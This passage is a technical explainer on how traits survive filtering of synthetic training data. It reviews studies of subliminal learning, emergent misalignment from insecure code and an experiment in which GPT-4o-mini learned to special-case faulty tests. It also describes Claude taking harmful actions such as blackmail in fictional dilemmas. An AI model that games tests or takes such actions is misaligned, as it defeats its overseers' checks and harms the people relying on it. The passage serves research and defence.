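A fixed pool is the better choice if a stronger model wrote it and the student can't yet solve the problems, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with no successes. It also suits tasks where each attempt takes a lot of time or compute, such as long agent runs. In these cases, filtered SFT can first train the student until it sometimes succeeds.

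New samples become less useful as the model gets better at solving its training problems. In Chaudhry's runs on the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight samples had the same reward rose from 26–29% near the start to 61–70% near the end. By then, most of the computing used for new samples had no effect on the model and would have been better used on harder problems.

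## Checking what the reward could not see

Filtering and weighting select for what the verifier measures. The model still learns from whole texts, so it copies every other property of the kept samples at full strength. Suppose 30% of the solutions in a pool contain pointless padding, and call that trait $t$. After filtering, its share is

$$P(t \mid \text{pass}) = P(t)\,\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid t)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

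If padded and unpadded solutions pass equally often, the fraction equals 1 and the padded share stays at 30%. If padded ones pass 60% of the time and the others 40%, the share rises to 39%. In both cases, a student that used to pad 5% of its solutions would move toward the higher share, and its success rate would not reveal the change. Over-fitting to a reward model happens because the model gives a flaw higher scores, but padding stays in the filtered data even if it has no effect on the score.

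### Length, toxicity and taste

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) tracked how side traits like these pass from teacher to student. Two models, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, each answered 52,000 everyday prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned three models on each set of answers. The students' general performance changed little. But when LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral were each fine-tuned on the other's answers, the average length of their own answers more than doubled. Toxicity scores rose by at least 8% in five of the six teacher-student pairings, and by 40% in the worst one, although the prompts were neutral. Measures of social bias sometimes fell even when the teacher was the more biased model. A developer therefore can't predict the change from the teacher's traits and has to measure the student.

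Training also changed which answers the models preferred. When judging pairs of answers, Mixtral agreed with people 67% of the time before it was trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers and 57% afterwards. After training, it also chose answers from LLaMa2-based models more often. This is a reason not to have a student model judge its own teacher's data.

A developer can select for any trait that can be measured. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this active inheritance, and it amounts to best-of-$n$ selection with the trait as the score. Training LLaMa2-7B on the least toxic candidates lowered a measure of worst-case toxicity from 71.7 to 42.7, while training on randomly chosen candidates lowered it only to 70.5. Selecting for one trait may also change others, which the researchers did not track.

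### Cheating learned from honest solutions

A trait can also remain after filtering designed to remove it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote code for small tasks that each included one incorrect test case. The model could pass that test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for it. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. It cheated 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten attempts per task and kept only the honest solutions. They filtered out cheats with a judge model, then checked by hand and caught two or three it had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 samples without the system prompt. On new tasks of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before fine-tuning.

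The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. In one kept sample, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gives 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a condition to work around the bad test, then writes correct code. Half of the kept samples mention the tests, and 32% state an intention to pass them. The filter checked only whether the code cheated, so training taught the model to think about passing tests without being told to.

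In terms of the filtering formula, with $c$ for the system prompt, the training target for the plain prompt was

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)\,r(x,y)}{s(x,c)}$$

where $r$ is 1 for an honest solution and $s(x,c)$ is the share of honest solutions under that prompt. A model that copied this target perfectly would never cheat. But 146 samples don't produce a perfect copy, and the model seems to have picked up the interest in tests faster than the restraint that followed it.

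Two comparisons support this explanation. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same kind of filtering reduced cheating, as one would expect. They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, but in every model it was higher without the system prompt than with it. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers hadn't tried training on the code alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the whole effect.

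### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that looks unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student trains on the remaining outputs without the system prompt, and it sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

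Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point, and a simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$ and let the teacher have parameters $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in the outputs for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

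$$\delta\cdot\left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its own matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, and the result can have either sign. Real experiments differ from this analysis because the teacher often has a prompt instead of changed parameters, and the student sees only sampled numbers.

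In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories to test how much the starting point matters. They counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the animal's probability rose in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
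|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is usually much weaker without one. Exceptions include a 61-point rise between Pythia models with different weights and data order. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A person reading the samples one at a time would not notice a signal in these frequencies.

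Studies of larger models mostly found no transfer between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences by training Qwen on numbers from OLMo and OLMo on numbers from Qwen, and found no meaningful rise in either case. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated everyday requests. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting could raise the Nemotron student's score to 80.9%.

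Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on to each weight matrix, and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained under one system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under another.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about LoRA. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on. With 25,800 number sequences, a student trained with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained. But training all the weights also transferred the trait when there was far more data, and penalties that keep a model close to its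 starting point made transfer stronger. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without LoRA. The word "artifact" seems too dismissive, especially as small add-ons and large synthetic datasets are ordinary choices.

Ordinary text can carry more than numbers can. Feng, Springer and colleagues review work by Draganov and colleagues in which a preference passed between model families through answers to everyday requests, even after a judge model that knew the preference had removed suspicious answers. Later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in the text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher agent that had an unsafe habit but performed only safe tasks. The student picked up the habit despite keyword filters and a judge model. According to the paper, the filter can itself leave a pattern across the dataset that checks on single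 samples miss.

### Narrow faults with broad effects

Samples that pass a verifier can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% for malicious answers came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

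Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones. The researchers think a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. They propose that training can make bad advice more probable by strengthening a malicious character, which then shows up elsewhere. They found internal features that match this account, and amplifying one of them made the original GPT-4o misbehave.

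They also varied the share of bad data in sets of 6,000 samples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the samples to have the same effect. The main internal feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the behavioural test.

Later work suggests that such a test can miss a lot of misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat data. Even with up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5%. In another mix, a fifth of the samples were fish recipes with a poisonous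 ingredient. The model answered normally when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest dose, from an experiment that added wrong medical advice to a general instruction dataset. Adding 1% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of honesty under pressure by 25%, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8%. On a separate test of deception, Llama needed about 30% to show an effect, and its results rose and fell as the dose increased, so chance probably plays a part. Scores for general knowledge, maths and coding hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only those would have seen nothing wrong.

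The safe share depends on the model, the type of error and the test. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

A misalignment rate also means little without a comparison model trained on harmless data. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences. A judge model rated 5.88% of its answers as misaligned, which is about as high as some rates reported for models trained on malicious data.

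### What selection still prevents

Filtering is still worthwhile. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the advice or code was correct, so a filter that removed every bad sample would have prevented it. But an imperfect filter may leave enough bad samples to cause some misalignment. Suppose 40% of a pool is bad and the verifier keeps 90% of the good samples and 10% of the bad ones. The kept set is still about 7% bad, more than the 5% that left some misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' tests.

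Removing a few bad samples may do very little. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the samples made almost no difference. Training on a random 5%, about 300 samples, produced roughly the full effect.

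It matters which samples are removed. Paulo and colleagues estimated each sample's influence by comparing the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. A general harmfulness score was much less useful because all the samples were harmful. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports substantial reductions from removing the highest-scoring samples. Influence scores require a misaligned model, or at least a test for the bad behaviour, so they help to repair a known fault but can't guarantee that a pool has no others.

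### Changing the prompt, the generator or the explanation

The cheating experiment suggests a remedy: using the same mechanism in reverse. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, after a judge model had removed any in which Claude took the harmful option. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by a preference model's score worked even less well.

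They then added instructions to the system prompt during sampling that encouraged Claude to reason about its values, filtered the transcripts in the same way and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. All the transcripts in both datasets showed acceptable behaviour, so a filter on actions would score them equally, even though the sampling prompt had changed the reasoning. Such a filter would also not detect the problem with GPT-4o-mini's honest code, where the sampling prompt had made the reasoning worse.

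Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead. The developer keeps the flawed samples but adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. Two 2025 papers share the method's name. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), on instructing models to misbehave, finds that instructions work better if they strongly bring out the flaw before training, which a developer can easily test. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), on eliciting traits, warns that the flaw is still there and easy to bring back, for example by telling the model that it is evil. Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless instructions similar in form to the training instruction could trigger it.

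Using a generator from another model family is a sensible precaution against signals like those in the number lists. It protects much less against traits that other models can also learn from the text, so it is a poor reason to skip other checks. Length and toxicity changed when LLaMa2 and Mixtral learned from each other, and the reasoning about tests affected models other than the one that wrote it. A different family can also bring a style that lowers the student's scores, as happened when Qwen3-8B learned from GPT-OSS-120B.

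Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset contained explanations of why good behaviour is good. In these samples, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test Claude itself has to act. To make the data, Claude drafted and improved the users' questions, then answered them under a system prompt that encouraged agreement with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced the misalignment rate to about 1%, while reaching the same rate with dilemmas that resembled the test took 85 million tokens.

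Rewriting the answers had a larger effect than improving the questions. The rate was 19% without the rewriting and 2% without the improved questions. The advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, where the larger datasets of dilemmas had brought little improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles works better than using demonstrations alone. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of explanations. It does show that samples with the same acceptable behaviour can have very different effects on the model trained on them.

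### A checklist for the trained model

1. Keep a second verifier out of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the record of a training run, however complete, can't reveal the errors that its verifier misses, because it contains no other information about what is correct. Like the judge that compares outputs between rounds of filtering, the second verifier should have different weaknesses from the first. It should also play no part in choosing samples or checkpoints.

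2. Read some of the kept samples in full, including the reasoning. If 1% of them have a fault that a reader would recognise, 300 randomly chosen samples will include at least one such case 95% of the time. Rarer faults need more reading or a targeted search, like the search for words such as "test" that helped to find the missed cheats.

3. Compare the whole kept set with the model's own output on length, tone, refusals and any other trait that is easy to count. This can reveal patterns that no single sample shows, though a subliminal signal may still escape.

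4. Keep a record of the exact prompt behind each sample. If training will use a different prompt, check what the original one encouraged, even in samples that ended well.

5. Test behaviour that the reward did not target, such as honesty, safety and following instructions. Ask some of the questions in a neutral form and some with the format or subject of the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues' models failed mostly on the latter. Report each kind of behaviour separately, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate can go wrong in different ways.

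6. Run the same tests on the starting model and on a copy trained on harmless data of the same size and format. If only the model trained on the kept samples gets worse, test its earlier checkpoints. One of them may have learned most of the task before the problem appeared.
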